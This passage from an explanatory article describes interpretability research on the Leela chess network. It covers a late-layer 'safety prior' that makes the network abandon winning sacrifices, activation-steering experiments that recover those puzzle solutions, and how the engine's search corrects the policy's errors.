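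$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s \to m),$$

where $V(s \to m)$ is the estimate after the move, from the same player's side. For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate. More than half of it comes from the 16.9% probability that the policy still gives to the solution.

This shows that the policy and value heads agree, but not that the value is reasonable. The value head learned from games played with search, and search nearly always finds these solutions, so an accurate estimate should be close to the estimate after the winning move is played. Either the late layers also suppress the evidence of a win that the value head needs, or the earlier layers found a promising move without establishing that it wins.

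### A late shift towards safety

To find out what the late layers prefer, the researchers used Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose evaluation consists of terms that people can interpret, such as king safety and threats. For a term $c$, a move $m$ changes the evaluation by $\Delta c_m$. The concept preference of layer $\ell$ is the average change, weighted by the probabilities $\pi_\ell(m)$ read from that layer:

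$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m, \qquad \Delta c_m = c(s_m)-c(s),$$

where $s_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 hundredths of a pawn and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of −25. If a later layer gives them 20% and 80%, the preference rises to 0.

In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This fits the replacement of sacrifices by quiet moves, but doesn't explain why those moves are chosen. The late layers also play far better, so the shift may simply reflect that good moves in ordinary positions are safer than the captures and checks that the early layers favour.

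### Steering against safety

The steering experiment tests the cause more directly. For each concept and layer, the researchers computed how a small change in the activations would alter the full network's concept preference. They averaged this gradient over all 64 squares and 10,000 positions, scaled it to a unit vector $\hat v$, and added it to every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v.$$

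Here $\bar n$ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the constant in Leela's layers) sets the strength and sign. They chose the strength using a random half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 splits.

The best result came from an edit after layer 13 that made Leela less inclined to reduce the opponent's threats, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random directions, with strengths chosen the same way, performed much worse on average. When all the concepts were candidates, the selection procedure picked one related to safety in every split.

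At a fixed strength of $\alpha = -0.5$, Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. This is strong evidence that the direction affects whether Leela keeps the solution.

Steering also helped with 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Based on the published percentages, these account for about 235 of the 519 gains. Steering therefore promotes moves that had never ranked first, as well as preventing Leela from discarding solutions.

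An edit much earlier in the network, after layer 2, made Leela favour attacks on the opponent's king. This raised the general solve rate to 92.1%, though Leela then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that Leela now solved, the right move's probability changed little through the intermediate layers. About three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the last layer, which suggests that the edit mostly weakened the late reversal.

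### What "safety prior" explains

Sandmann and colleagues call the late preference a "safety prior", meaning a tendency that works well in the positions Leela trained on. They did not trace it to particular neurons or attention heads, and they acknowledge that they don't know precisely how Leela implements it. In a more specific example of a defensive feature interfering with tactics, the g2 pawn made a newer Leela network miss a mate in one, although most of that mechanism is also unexplained.

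One simpler explanation is that steering makes Leela play more captures, checks and sacrifices. Nearly all the solutions begin with such moves, so this would raise the score without affecting a representation of safety. The researchers found some support for this explanation. Concepts that better distinguish these types of move also tend to work better for steering, with rank correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the general solve rate. But three of the four safety concepts improved the score more than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, only slightly exceeded the prediction and helped only in the last layers.

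The results support a preference related to risk, but they do not identify it as a rule heuristic in the sense used for Othello-GPT. Researchers know when neuron L1N421 activates and what effect it has. For the safety prior, they have only found a direction that changes the output and proposed an interpretation of it.

The late layers might instead be accounting for uncertain evidence. If look-ahead often signals a winning sacrifice when there is none, giving the sacrifice a low probability could be the best prediction, even though it would look like a mistake in every puzzle where the sacrifice works. The forgotten puzzles include only sacrifices that work, so they cannot show whether the late layers lower the probability of sacrifices too much in general. The control with losing sacrifices would help here too.

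### The training target and search

Leela's policy learns to predict how a search distributes its visits among moves, so it would be right to favour the quiet moves if the search did too. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search from Leela's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and the right move was the most visited in 99.4% of the puzzles.

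In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the policy after layer 13 had a lower training loss against this target than the final policy did. The objective would therefore have penalised the reversal if these positions had occurred in training, but they most likely did not. The reversal is an error of generalisation, because a tendency that lowers the average loss over many ordinary positions can still give the wrong answer in rare ones.

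The complete engine corrects most of these errors. Its search chooses which move to explore by adding the move's estimated value $Q(a)$ to a bonus based on the policy:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$P(a)$ is the policy's probability for move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to $a$ so far, and $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. A low probability delays the first visit to the winning move. After that visit, the value head usually gives the improved position a higher value, and the search returns to the move.

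The table shows how often the engine plays the right first move when it can search a given number of positions, or nodes. The version labelled "layer 13" takes its policy from that layer but still uses the full network's value head.

| Nodes | Forgotten, full policy (%) | Forgotten, layer 13 (%) | Solved, full policy (%) | Solved, layer 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 |
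| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 99.98 | 98.6 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 | over 99.99 | 99.6 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 | over 99.99 | 99.9 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.99 |

With a single node, the engine plays the policy's first choice. Even in these puzzles, the last layer helps more often than it hurts, correcting that choice in about 5,500 of the solved ones and spoiling it in about 3,800 of the forgotten ones. Its advantage is much larger in ordinary games, at 598 Elo points, probably because most tempting sacrifices in those games do not work.

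Across both puzzle sets, the full policy solves 73% of puzzles with one node of search and the layer 13 policy solves 68%, but with eight nodes the layer 13 policy solves 92% and the full policy 88%. Search can quickly reject a bad sacrifice that the policy suggests, but it takes longer to find a good one to which the policy gives almost no probability. The sets leave out puzzles that no layer solves and contain no quiet positions, so these results do not imply that the engine would play better games without its last layer.
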